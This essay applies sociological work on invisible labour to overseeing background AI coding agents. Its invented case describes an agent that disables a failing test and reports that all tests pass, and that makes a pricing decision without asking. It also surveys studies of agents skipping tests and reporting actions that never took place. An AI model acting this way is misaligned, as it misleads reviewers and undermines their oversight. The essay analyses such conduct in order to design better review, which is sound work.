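# Overseeing AI agents whose work happens out of sight

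## Invisible work and background agents

A background agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task with software tools while the person who assigned the task is not watching. Minutes or hours later, it returns a result, usually with a short written summary of what it did. The person responsible for the result has normally seen none of the work. Programmers use these agents to fix bugs and build features, and other people use them to gather material for a market study or reconcile a month of expenses.

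Sociologists have studied a human version of this situation since the 1980s. They call it "invisible work", meaning work that a result depends on but that escapes notice, measurement or recognition. Housework is the standard example, and much nursing and office work also qualifies. They asked how such work comes to go unnoticed and what happens to the people who do it when it is made visible. They developed their concepts for people, so some fit agents well and others badly.

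### One night's run

In this invented case, Ines is a developer at a company that sells software by monthly subscription. Customers who switch plans mid-month have been complaining that the company charges them twice for the day of the switch. At 6:30 one evening, Ines asks a coding agent to find out why this happens and fix it, then goes home. The agent works on a copy of the company's code on a rented machine, where it can read and edit files, run commands and open customer tickets. By eight the next morning, it has opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the code customers use.

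The pull request contains a diff, the list of lines that the change adds to or removes from a set of files. This one adds 41 lines and removes 12 across three files. The work report, the agent's own account of what it did and achieved, appears above the diff. In six sentences, the agent explains that a function counted the day of the switch under both plans, that it has corrected the function and added a test for the fault, and that all tests pass. A green tick from the company's automatic test system appears next to the report.

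There is also a much longer document that Ines has not opened. The trajectory is the ordered record of the run: her request, the agent's messages, its tool calls (instructions to other programs, such as a command to run the tests) and whatever the tools returned. This one has 212 tool calls in it, and a patient reader would learn a fair amount from them:

- The agent had to decide which plan should bear the charge for the day of the switch. It chose the new plan, because an old comment in the code seemed to point that way.
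- Around eleven the test database stopped responding, and the agent restarted it.
- Its first repair broke the invoices of customers who pay by the year, so it threw that repair away.
- It started a subagent, meaning a second agent that does part of the task, to look for other places where the code counts days in the same way. The subagent returned a list of two places. The agent corrected both and did not ask how thorough the search had been.
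- An older test, about refunds, kept failing. The agent switched it off.

The sentence "all tests pass" is true of the tests that ran, which did not include the disabled refund test. The diff shows the disabled test as one line among 41, and the choice between the two plans as a changed comparison sign. The company also stores the trajectory, which Ines could read, but that might take most of her morning, and she handed the task over to save time. She will probably judge the night's work by the report, the tick and a quick look through the diff.

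### Seeing work through indicators

People can watch an activity from start to finish and still not see it as work. In *Invisible Work*, Kaplan Daniels (1987) started from the ordinary meaning of "work", which is what people have to do to get paid. This excludes anything unpaid, including much of what women do at home. People also believe that one should contribute to society by working, so those whose activities don't count as work miss out on respect as well as money. Kaplan Daniels was especially interested in the effort of arranging daily life and keeping institutions going.

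Lucy Suchman, who studied office work and its technology first-hand, examined how organisations represent work in schedules, process charts and job descriptions. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1995 article *Making work visible*, she compares these representations to maps, which include some things and leave out others to suit a purpose. Airline ground staff, for instance, track planes so that they can coordinate with one another, and management uses the same tracking to evaluate them. Suchman also found that representations tend to get cruder with distance from the work. Lawyers at one firm, for example, had a naive idea of the interpretive task their own paralegals performed. Fuller recording does not fix this by itself, because viewers misread even video recordings of people at work, in ways that favour the official view of how the technology should function. This suggests that storing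 every trajectory may not be enough to solve the problem of background agents.

The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss put the idea most generally in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), which begins with the claim that "no work is inherently either visible or invisible". Observers always infer that work was done from a selection of indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count depends on the setting. The article, which is included in full in the German collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (Star, 2017), takes its best illustration from a study of a convent. People outside ask the nuns to pray for the sick, and there is always a waiting list. Nuns too old to scrub floors, some of them bedridden, would count as retired anywhere else, but in the convent they keep working through the requests, and the other nuns can tell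 because the list gets shorter.

Ines is in a similar position to an outsider looking at that list. The green tick, the diff and the report are indicators from which she infers that someone, or something, found the cause of a fault and removed it. Each of the several steps in that inference can fail. The tick depends on which tests ran, and the list of other affected places depends on a search that only the subagent carried out. In the 1990s, Star and Strauss observed that changes in industrial practice were already making such chains of inference longer.

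### How work drops out of sight

In one of the three forms of invisibility that Star and Strauss describe, the employer sees the work and its product but treats the worker as a non-person. Their example is domestic service, and much of their material comes from Judith Rollins, a sociologist who took jobs as a maid and interviewed many other domestic workers. One employer and her son carried on intimate conversations in front of Rollins as if the room were empty. Another turned the heating down when she went out, although the maid was still in the house. Yet the same employers who failed to see the worker as a person supervised her closely, sometimes down to each movement, and one couple hid a tape recorder in a worker's bedroom.

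For the overnight run, this form of invisibility concerns identity. The agent worked under Ines's account, so the company's records attribute the change to her. They don't show which model did the work, its standing instructions or its permissions. Suppose that in three months an accountant asks who decided to bill the day of the switch to the new plan. The records list Ines, who never knew there was a decision to make, so the accountant is left without an answer, whether or not this also wrongs the agent.

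Nurses are Star and Strauss's example of the opposite arrangement, in which everyone in a hospital can see the workers but their work goes unnoticed under the general heading of "care". Hospitals routinely threw away nursing notes once a patient had gone home, and a group of nurses in Iowa responded by classifying everything nurses do. Something similar happens to agents once their users are used to them. "The agent fixed the double charge" leaves out the restarted database, the discarded repair and the choice between the plans, much as "care" leaves out the details of a nurse's shift.

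People deliberately keep some background work out of sight. Musicians do not let the audience hear them practise, and published science shows less of the trial and error than of the results. A pull request similarly presents the finished work. It leaves out the abandoned repair, which is reasonable because most reviewers do not want to read about dead ends. In this case, though, the dead end showed that invoices for annual customers depend on the same function.

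In the remaining form, abstract indicators replace both the work and the people. People who have never seen the work firsthand use a few numbers taken from the workplace to distribute money and staff. Star and Strauss cite a study of cleaners in Finnish companies by Yrjö and Ritva Engeström. Visible cleanliness and a fixed cleaning schedule were used to measure good work, but they were poor measures where the real concern was bacteria, air quality or allergies.

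Ines's manager looks at a monthly chart instead of reading pull requests. It shows how many pull requests agents have opened, how many his team has merged and what share passed the tests. The overnight run improves all three figures by exactly as much as it would have if the agent had found out why the refund test was failing. If he cuts review time because the pass rate is high, he is relying on a figure that an agent can raise by switching tests off. Star and Strauss were mostly thinking of distant managers who manipulate the numbers. This case goes further because the worker can change them too, with or without anything we would call intent.

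Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to a journal issue that she edited with Yrjö Engeström, sorts the field differently, into four kinds of invisible work:

| Kind of invisible work | Nardi's example | In the overnight run |
|---|---|---|
| Work in places nobody sees | Reference librarians behind the scenes | A rented machine at night |
| Work that passes for routine but takes knowledge and problem solving | Telephone operators | "Fixing a bug", which included a pricing decision |
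| Work by people nobody notices | Domestic workers | A weak fit; at most, the unnamed agent behind Ines's account |
| Informal processes outside any job description | Gossip, storytelling, open-ended meetings | The restart, the change of approach, the handover to the subagent |

The case of the telephone operators includes measurements, which are rare in this literature. Michael Muller studied operators at US West, an American telephone company, who answered requests for directory assistance. Management regarded the job as rote. Researchers had also missed the knowledge in it, because their methods captured repetitive steps and, as Muller complained, "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out". A design for a partly automated service, based on the idea of a standard call, turned out poorly. Muller and his colleagues then worked through the job with operators and redesigned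 the dialogue between caller, machine and operator. The new version did better than the first prototype on customer acceptance, operator acceptance and time per inquiry. This is decent evidence that looking at hidden work can improve a system, though it covers only operators and one service.

### Articulation work

Nardi's informal processes overlap with what Strauss had earlier called articulation work, the coordinating and repairing that keeps a task on course. *The Articulation of Project Work* (Strauss, 1988) defines it as the specifics of putting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that work keeps flowing. Every project needs it, even those with experienced staff and a good plan, because something unforeseen always turns up. People tend to notice it only when a disruption is bad enough to force a rearrangement of money, staff or responsibilities.

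Strauss calls the secretaries of research projects unsung coordinators, and Star and Strauss show what the coordination consists of. For example, secretaries chatting in an office are exchanging information about their bosses, which smooths the dealings between those bosses. They are also building up the favours that get an unusual request through quickly, and they sometimes keep a tiresome customer at bay. None of this appears in a job description, and a consultant walking through the office takes the chatting as a sign that they have too little to do. If the company stops the chatting, it also loses coordination it was getting for free, and it may not realise this for some time.

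The overnight run is full of articulation work, such as restarting the database and dropping a repair that had broken something else. The subagent's work has a close human parallel, which Strauss discusses, in Star's study of an artificial intelligence research group in the 1980s. A researcher there would carve out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it to the main project. According to Strauss, restoring it can become difficult when the articulation work is delegated, distributed and tacit, and when people have a lot of discretion. All of those conditions hold for the subagent. It decided alone what counted as a similar place in the code, the list it returned included no record of that decision, and the first agent built the list into the repair.

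Some articulation work remained for Ines too. Someone has to tell customer support that the fault is gone, and someone should ask the finance department about the day of the switch. Star and Strauss expected this. Borrowing from the social critic Ivan Illich, they argue that technical help seldom eliminates work and instead moves it, sometimes to the machine and just as often to other people. Their example is a publishing system that spares scientists in distant laboratories duplicated effort and delay, but disrupts the technicians' reporting schedules and gives the secretaries more data to enter.

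For the same reason, they do not recommend more visibility in itself. Making some work visible can hide other work, and describing work in more detail can bring more surveillance or bookkeeping. They suggest that designers ask whether a system saves effort for everyone equally, and whether people on site can adjust what is visible and for how long. Designers should also check that the system preserves the distance colleagues now keep from one another's work, and should treat the whole specification as a set of trade-offs.

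### Where the analogy is weak

Most of this literature took the side of workers who did something valuable and got no credit for it. Kaplan Daniels wanted a wider concept of work to dignify their labour and win them respect. Star and Strauss write about the Wages for Housework campaign, the 1996 Canadian census, which was the first to ask about unpaid work, and nurses who wanted their work recorded in the patient's file.

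With her agent, Ines has to worry that the refund test was failing for a good reason, that customers will start receiving wrong refunds next week, and that no one will be able to say who decided to switch the test off. Unchecked errors and results that nobody answers for are a bigger concern with background agents than who gets credit. Managers who could not see the work of operators or secretaries undervalued it, but a user who cannot see an agent's work may easily overestimate it. As an example of such undervaluing, Nardi reports that when Apple closed its corporate library in a round of budget cuts, one executive thought the engineers should already know what was in there. Researchers who looked closely at human work kept finding more skill than the organisation had assumed, whereas someone reading an agent's trajectory has to be prepared to find less skill than expected. The sociology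 gives good reasons to look at hidden work but not much help in recognising mistakes.

The worker's own account also has a different role when the worker is an agent. Suchman regarded the ability to represent one's own work as a form of power, and she wanted descriptions to come from knowledge of the work instead of from idealised versions drawn up at a distance. Fieldworkers therefore went to the operators and the nurses to correct what management believed. An agent's work report resembles this first-hand testimony but can be false, so a reviewer needs to check it instead of using it to correct other accounts.

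Some human work is left unseen for good reasons, which apply only partly to agents. Star and Strauss mention teachers and nurses who quietly keep their view of the whole pupil or patient out of bureaucratic categories. Nardi, describing a paper by Libby Bishop in the same journal issue, adds that people need room for small adjustments they do not have to account for, and that work becomes stressful without it. A similar defence is hard to make for an agent that omits its choice of the new plan, and the reason for it, from its work report. The defence is still strong for the customers and colleagues whose tickets and messages end up in the agent's trajectory.

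Labour process theory, a Marxist tradition, comes closer to the supervisor's side of the problem. Qin and Cheon (2026) propose it in *Labor, Capital, and Machine* as a remedy for the classic workplace studies, which they argue looked mainly at "horizontal" relations, or how workers coordinate with each other, and neglected the "vertical" relation between labour and capital. According to the theory, an employer buys a capacity to work and then has to turn it into actual work, and this gap explains the constant pressure to supervise. Ines faces a roughly similar gap, since she can use a capable system but has no assurance about what it will do with her request. But the theory attributes the gap to conflict with people whose will the employer never fully controls and who are paid less than the value they produce. The part about wages does not apply to an agent. Whether an agent can have aims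 that diverge from its user's is a serious question, but a theory of wage labour has little to offer on it.

Applying this literature to agents is therefore an inference. Kaplan Daniels, Suchman, Strauss and Star all wrote about people, and no published study seems to have tried an oversight design from their work on agents. The human cases make it plausible that a reviewer who sees only the report, the diff and the tick will overlook consequential decisions, but nobody has measured this claim in this form. Researchers could easily test it by showing the same pull request to two groups of developers, giving one group a short list of the choices the agent made along the way, and counting how many people in each group notice the missing refund test.

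## Deciding what must be seen, when and by whom

Ines's company could respond to the disabled refund test by telling developers to read more. But that would use up the time the agent saves, so the company should first work out which parts of a run somebody has to see. One way to do this takes four steps:

1. List the indicators that people rely on now.
2. Write down what each one can and cannot show.
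3. Name who needs to see what, and what they would do about it.
4. Decide whether each person should look before the run, during it or afterwards.

Nobody seems to have tested this sequence as a whole. The research behind its parts ranges from organisation theory to interviews with developers, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

### What the indicators can show

For the overnight run, the indicators in Star and Strauss's sense are few enough to write out.

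| Indicator | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | The tests that ran have passed | Whether those tests covered what Ines wanted, or whether the agent switched any off |
| Diff | Every line the agent changed | What the agent tried and dropped, and what it did outside the files, such as restarting the database |
| Work report | What the agent presents as its work | Whether the account is true or complete |
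| The manager's chart | How many changes went through | Anything about a particular change |
| No complaints | Nobody has reported a fault | Whether anybody would have noticed one |

In practice, people probably rely most on the green tick. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), a paper on diagnosing coding agents from their trajectories, cites earlier findings that a change can pass permissive tests and still miss what the developer intended. Ines's tests would have this problem even if the agent had left them all on, because nobody wrote them to settle which plan should bear the charge for the day of the switch.

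The diff has a different gap, since it shows little of how the code was produced. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding agent's trajectory into four kinds of content and gives each a use in review. The user's request establishes what the software should do. The agent's messages contain its plans, assumptions and claims of completion, which are for the reviewer to verify. Tool calls show what the agent did and how far its actions reached, and tool outputs give evidence of failures and the limits of testing.

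This division helps Ines know where to look. "All tests pass" is a message, the edit that switched off the refund test is a tool call, and the failure that prompted the edit is in the tool output. If she wants to know why the test was failing, a few lines of output may help her more than reading more of the agent's messages.

### Judging results or judging conduct

Organisation theorists have a long-standing account of when to inspect finished work and when to watch people do it. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organisation can measure essentially two things, the behaviour of its employees and the results of that behaviour. The choice depends on whether it can measure the result, and on whether it understands the process well enough to specify the right steps. He gave an example for each combination:

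| | The right procedure is clear | The right procedure is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is easy to measure** | Apollo moon programme: judge either | Fashion boutique: judge results |
| **The result is hard to measure** | Tin-can plant: judge conduct | Research laboratory: neither works well |

A supervisor in a tin-can plant who sees every worker and machine follow the correct steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can specify the correct steps for a fashion buyer, but the shop can count her sales and markdowns. A laboratory may wait fifty years to learn what a discovery was worth, so it relies instead on hiring scientists whose long training has given them the right values. Apollo's result was easy to judge, since the capsule either came back or it didn't, but hundreds of ground controllers still watched every step because a single failure would have done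 too much harm.

*Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) combined this scheme with agency theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. It treated information about conduct as something an organisation can buy, for example by paying for more managers or better reporting. It also noted that results depend partly on luck, so they don't always match the effort behind them.

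She tested the theory on 54 small shops in a Californian shopping centre. She treated shops that paid salespeople a salary as controlling conduct, and shops that paid commission as controlling results. Salaries were more common where the selling job was routine, as the theory predicts. Her model classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% if every shop were put in the larger group.

That is reasonable support for the theory in retail pay, but software agents are quite different. Commission works because the salesperson wants the money and bears some of the risk, and a company can't motivate an agent that way in the middle of a run. The theory's advice on what to measure plausibly still applies. A record of the agent's conduct is also easier to collect, because Ines's company already stores the trajectory, but someone still has to read 212 tool calls.

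The overnight task spans more than one cell of Ouchi's table, so it helps to split it up. Whether customers still pay twice is a result Ines can measure by running last month's plan changes through the new code and counting the charges. Switching off a failing test is a matter of conduct, and the right procedure is easy to state. The agent should either leave the test on or stop and ask.

The choice between the two plans is harder to classify because it is a pricing decision. No test can measure whether the agent got it right, and no sequence of steps in the code would produce the answer. Ouchi's laboratory would rely on careful selection here, and choosing a well-trained model is a rough equivalent, but it is simpler to ask the company's finance department.

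The Apollo example shows that, whatever the other considerations, it also matters whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose the agent could send refunds to real customers. The company should check each step beforehand, even if it could count the wrong refunds perfectly the next day, because by then the money would be gone.

### How often a pass hides a poor process

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often coding agents succeed through the kind of luck Eisenhardt remarked on. The study covers runs of OpenHands, a coding agent that can work with different language models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests that decide whether a repair succeeds. Of 1,136 passing runs, the paper classifies 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached a passing result through a deficient process, such as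 repeating failed attempts, skipping checks, or exploring, editing and testing in a muddled order.

A program made these classifications. It first labelled every step as exploring, implementing, verifying or bookkeeping. It then merged several passing runs on the same task into a map of routes known to work, leaving out the run it was about to score. Finally, it scored that run out of 100 on criteria including how much of a known route the agent covered and how sensibly it moved from exploring to editing to checking. Passing the tests earned 10 of those points. A passing run that scored below 47 counted as lucky.

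The 122 runs differ a good deal in how worrying they are:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent kept trying until something worked | 42 |
| It made a partial repair that got through gaps in the tests | 41 |
| It made a short repair and did not verify it | 19 |
| It took a valid but unusual route | 15 |
| It explored at great length without focus | 5 |

The 15 unusual routes are arguably not deficient, and without them the share falls to 9.4%. Ines should worry most about the 41 partial repairs, which make up 3.6% of all passing runs, because their result itself is incomplete. An agent that makes mistakes on the way to a sound repair has mostly wasted computing time, though the same habits would be dangerous in a task with irreversible steps.

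The 10.7% figure also depends on the cut-off the researchers chose. They took it from a pilot of 278 runs, in which a value close to it best separated passing from failing runs under a different weighting of similar measures. Five software engineers and two language models checked a sample of the step labels and agreement was very high, but they checked only single steps, not the verdict that a whole run was lucky. The figure also covers only the 47 of the 60 tasks that had enough passing runs to build a map, so it leaves out the tasks that agents rarely solved.

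The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% for one model to 23.2% for another, and companies have since moved on to newer models, so the 10.7% figure is not a reliable forecast for any particular company's agent. The study does establish that agents can pass a test while working in very different ways, and that the share of lucky passes depends heavily on the model. Ines's company would have to read a sample of its own passing runs to estimate its share.

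### What developers do now

Developers already have habits for overseeing agents, and a new review procedure will have to compete with them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they work with coding agents. They found four forms of oversight work, meaning the work of instructing, watching, checking and correcting agents. Developers set limits in advance, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They also drew up plans with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed what it produced.

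Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did only glanced at it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because developers had already cut the work into small pieces that agents finished quickly. Watching also had limited benefit. One developer said that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when given the right context, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

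Review afterwards got most of their attention, and they found it laborious. Reading code is slower when someone else wrote it, and each correction can change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to read the whole thing again. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did.
- They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.
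- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasons and its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know themselves.

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. A third, by contrast, read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked.

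Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair and suggests designing for them. If reviewers are going to trust a green tick, the test system should not show one when the agent has switched off a test. One developer proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. That could work for some software, but only if the agent cannot edit the tests, and Ines's agent could. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas is the hardest shortcut to make safe, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least likely to spot a mistake by chance.

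The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most had generous budgets and used agents daily. They also delegated fairly small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people oversee overnight runs. Live watching may be even rarer during those runs because the person in charge has gone home.

### Why waiting for complaints fails

A company might skip most of this and investigate only when somebody reports a problem. The best evidence on what users notice comes from Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user did not expect, and sorted these failures into 23 categories.

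Ines would recognize several of the categories. "Under-escalation" means taking a consequential step without asking, as her agent did when it chose between the two plans. "Deceptive optimization" means appearing to succeed without meeting the user's aim. In one post, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

Reddit posts can show that a kind of failure exists, but not how common it is, since people post about what annoys or surprises them. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users as well. Each read short scenarios for five of the categories, said whether they had encountered that failure, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories that users rated as more severe also tended to be harder to notice, in their view. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would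 mean that the two orderings were exact opposites. The categories rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting actions that never took place.

If users are right about this, waiting for complaints will reveal the wrong failures. Excessive flattery is visible in the agent's replies, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it reported experiencing it. Only 4 of 17 reported experiencing deceptive optimization. It could be rare, or it could usually go undetected, and the survey results don't show which. Ines's company faces the same ambiguity if a month goes by without a complaint about refunds.

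However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and 187 of the 365 ratings came from people who had experienced the failure. Those people rated failures as less serious and easier to notice than did people who found the failure plausible but hadn't experienced it. A category that few people have experienced will therefore look more serious and harder to notice, partly because more of its raters were imagining the failure, and this could account for some of the correlation. The ratings also reflect opinions about how noticeable failures are, and nobody measured how many failures users missed.

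The case against waiting for complaints holds whatever the exact correlation is. People can only complain about what they notice, so an absence of complaints is poor evidence about failures that are hard to see. They also forget some of what they notice. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a failure without any prompting, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories, and nobody mentioned flattery. A company that wants to learn from its users should therefore ask about particular failures ("did the agent change or skip a test?") rather than whether they have had any problems.

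### Who looks, and what they can do about it

Seeing a problem is of little use to someone who cannot act on it, and a stop button is of little use to someone who cannot see the problem. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
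- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the user can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh argue that the makers of agents tend to provide for intervention but neglect knowledge and observation, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. On the morning after the run, for example, Ines can refuse to merge the change, but she has no reason to. She doesn't know that this agent sometimes switches off tests, and the evidence that it did so this time is a single line in the diff.

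The four conditions come from an argument supported by fieldwork, mainly in a computational biology laboratory. In one example from the laboratory, an agent reached an acceptable number by the wrong method. No experiment shows that meeting all four conditions leads to fewer failures. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works are not independent. The conditions are still useful as a checklist, because a company can ask which of the four each of its named overseers lacks.

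The people on the list need different things. Passi and Singh recommend clear controls for individual users and a way to contest what the agent produced. Teams need review practices and a way to escalate problems, and organisations need audit procedures and lasting records. Regulators or professional bodies may have their own requirements. The organisation should also say in advance who may halt a run, withdraw the agent's credentials, demand a rerun, inspect the trajectory or contest a result. At Ines's company, the finance department needs only one clear question about pricing, not the trajectory, which also contains customers' messages.

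When each person should look depends largely on what they have to decide. Checking before the run suits anything that someone can foresee or that nobody could undo later, such as the agent's permissions. For consequential or vague tasks, Mittal and colleagues suggest a dry run in which the user previews and corrects the whole sequence of work.

Some decisions only come up once the agent is at work. Nobody is watching at eleven at night, so these decisions need a checkpoint, where the run stops until a person or an automatic check lets it continue. Waiting for a person could hold up Ines's run until morning, so it makes sense to reserve that kind of checkpoint for decisions that would be hard to reverse. Reviewing the work afterwards is suitable for results that someone can measure, provided the evidence comes from the system itself and not from the agent's report.

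The four steps might produce the table below for the overnight run. The entries are judgments about an invented case, and a company that sold medical software would presumably have someone see more of the items before or during the run.

| What someone must see | Visible now as | What to judge | Who looks | When and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether customers pay once for the day of the switch | A green tick | Result | Ines | After: she runs last month's plan changes through the new code and counts the charges |
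| Which plan bears the charge | A changed comparison sign in the diff | Neither; a person has to decide | Finance department | Before, if Ines foresees the question; otherwise at a checkpoint |
| The disabled refund test | One line in the diff | Conduct | Ines | During: an automatic check blocks the edit. After: she reads the test's output before merging |
| Other places that count days the same way | Two corrections in the diff | Result | A colleague who knows the billing code | After: a second, independent search |
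| Whether yearly invoices still work | Nothing, since the agent discarded the repair that broke them | Result | Ines | After: she runs a batch of yearly invoices |
| The database restart | Nothing | Conduct | Whoever runs the test machines | Before: they decide whether the agent may restart it. After: they get a notice |
| Which customer tickets the agent opened | Nothing | Conduct | Whoever is responsible for customer data | Before: they limit access to tickets about this fault |
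| Which model ran, with what instructions and permissions | Ines's name on the change | Conduct | An accountant or auditor, perhaps months later | Before: the company stores these details as the run starts |

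## Choosing the categories of the record

Compiling that table took a close reading of one run, and nobody at Ines's company will do that every morning. To see the same things in the next hundred runs, the company needs a short record with fixed headings to go with each trajectory. The choice of headings matters because reviewers will mostly notice what the headings cover.

Suppose the company starts with four categories: the fault, its cause, the files changed and the test result. The overnight run fits them easily. Customers paid twice for the day they switched plans because a function counted that day under both plans, the agent changed three files, and all tests pass. But a reviewer who relies on the form won't learn about the choice between the plans, the database restart, the discarded repair, the subagent's search or the disabled refund test, because the form has no place for them.

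The trajectory already records almost everything, but it is too long to read. Any shorter record has to group different events under one heading and leave others out. *How things (actor-net)work* (Bowker and Star, 1996) describes a classification system as a set of boxes for sorting things in order to do some kind of work with them. Practical limits can determine how many boxes there are. The original International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time, and a form with 20,000 boxes would be practically unusable. When designers choose the categories, they also decide what users of the system will be able to see.

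### How nurses classified their work

In *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), the main example of categories for unnoticed work is the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), which a team at the University of Iowa first published in 1992. Bowker and Star attended the team's meetings and interviewed many of the nurses involved. They treat such schemes as a moral matter because classifications "give advantage or they give suffering".

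The Iowa nurses wanted their work recorded. Hospitals did not bill for nursing separately, and one nurse complained that "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room". When nurses stood in for physical therapists at weekends, the payment sometimes went to the physical therapy department. Nurses also resented the disposal of their notes. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, quotes a standard 1990 textbook on medical records, according to which some hospitals remove nursing notes from patients' files to make the files less bulky.

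The team made three arguments for a standard vocabulary. Researchers could use it to compare how patients in many hospitals responded to the same kind of nursing. It would also give the profession its own body of knowledge to defend. Hospitals were also moving their records onto computers, and those records would omit nursing entirely unless someone described it in terms a computer could store.

The team built the classification by listing what nurses do, then revising the list with a network of nursing researchers through surveys, focus groups and trials in hospitals. The original system had 336 interventions, each with a label, a definition, a set of activities and some background reading. "Cough Enhancement", for example, groups what a nurse does to help a patient breathe.

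To be listed, an intervention had to be something nurses did and had to have support in the research literature, so one team member whose proposal failed planned to publish a paper about the intervention and then resubmit the proposal, citing that paper. Leech therapy did have research behind it, but the team kept it out of the first edition for fear that critics would seize on its medieval associations. The team added it to the second edition, when they felt their reputation was secure. The first edition therefore listed only nursing work that the team could defend to sceptical outsiders.

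The Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC) includes "Humor", but the entry was hard to write. NIC defines it as helping the patient to perceive, appreciate and express what is funny, in order to establish relationships, among other purposes. Nurses use humor while doing other things, so they can't chart when it starts or finishes. It is also unclear whether sarcasm counts, or how a hospital would charge for humor. The team made humor, which had been part of a nurse's personality, an item in the job description and divided it into fifteen activities, such as finding out what kind of humor the patient appreciates and how the patient usually responds to it.

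### Three aims that conflict

According to *Sorting Things Out*, designers of a work classification have three aims that they can't fully achieve together. They want comparability, so that a label means the same thing in every hospital. They also want to make unrecorded work visible and to leave workers some control, meaning room to use their own judgment.

Each ward needs words for its own work if the record is to make that work visible, but comparing wards requires them all to use the same words. The team's validation studies suggested that several specialties would routinely use between 20% and 80% of the terms. The classification was strong in complex physiological care, which its developers specialised in, but community health nurses found their own work thinly covered. The team's rule of thumb was that hospitals should adopt all the labels and definitions unchanged, but could make modest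 changes to the activities listed under them. If community nurses had invented their own label, it would have made their work visible locally, but nobody could have compared that work with anything elsewhere.

The conflict between comparability and control came up at the hospitals testing NIC. Some wanted the team to specify the activities exactly, so that a computer could respond to a given diagnosis with one well-defined set of steps. Bowker and Star note that this kind of decision support works everywhere only if every hospital does the steps the same way, which takes the choice of steps away from the bedside nurse.

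Visibility and control conflict once someone quantifies the visible work. Ina Wagner studied nursing information systems in France, including a scheme that gave each care activity a number of time units. Nurses who used it learned to assess patients' needs in terms of working time.

Many nurses feared something similar from NIC. A manager who can see nursing as a list of separate tasks can time them and give the ones that look unskilled to lower-paid staff. Joanne McCloskey, one of NIC's two principal architects, thought nurses should face these questions openly: "It may create some problems, but it forces nursing into the mainstream". The team also standardised the interventions but deliberately did not fix exactly how a nurse carries them out, which makes the work harder to break up and reassign.

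The same restraint kept the classification usable. When an entry spelled out too much, such as shaking down a thermometer after taking a temperature, experienced nurses called it "NSS" ("No shit, Sherlock") and ignored it.

Both answers are arguments about what would happen, and there is less evidence of what did. Before studying the introduction of nursing care plans on a Norwegian psychiatric ward for the elderly, Ellingsen, Monteiro and Munkvold (2007) reviewed earlier research on such plans, which draw on NIC and similar vocabularies, in *Standardisation of work*. They call the use of the plans disappointing. In one survey they cite, nurses referred to care plans in handovers only 1% of the time, probably because nobody was keeping the plans up to date. In a British hospital, nurses rejected a care plan system because they felt it put record keeping ahead of patients. So a detailed record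 may fail because the people it is for stop using it, well before any manager uses it as a means of control.

An agent can fill in a form with little effort, so the British nurses' objection mostly no longer applies, but reading the form still takes effort. If the company's record has an entry for every file the agent opened, Ines will probably treat it as the nurses treated the thermometer.

### What a complete-looking record hides

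NIC's first edition concentrated on direct care, which nurses give to patients in person. One team member explained, "Nurses think that laying hands on patients is nursing," and said they would not have paid attention to a list that began with anything else. The edition left out indirect care, such as coordinating a patient's treatments and planning the discharge, and administrative care, such as supervising other nurses and coordinating units.

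Nurses have to check the resuscitation carts on every shift. If a hospital pays for nursing according to the classification and the classification omits these checks, the time spent on them looks like waste. The team came to accept this and added indirect care to the second edition, but administrative care was still missing.

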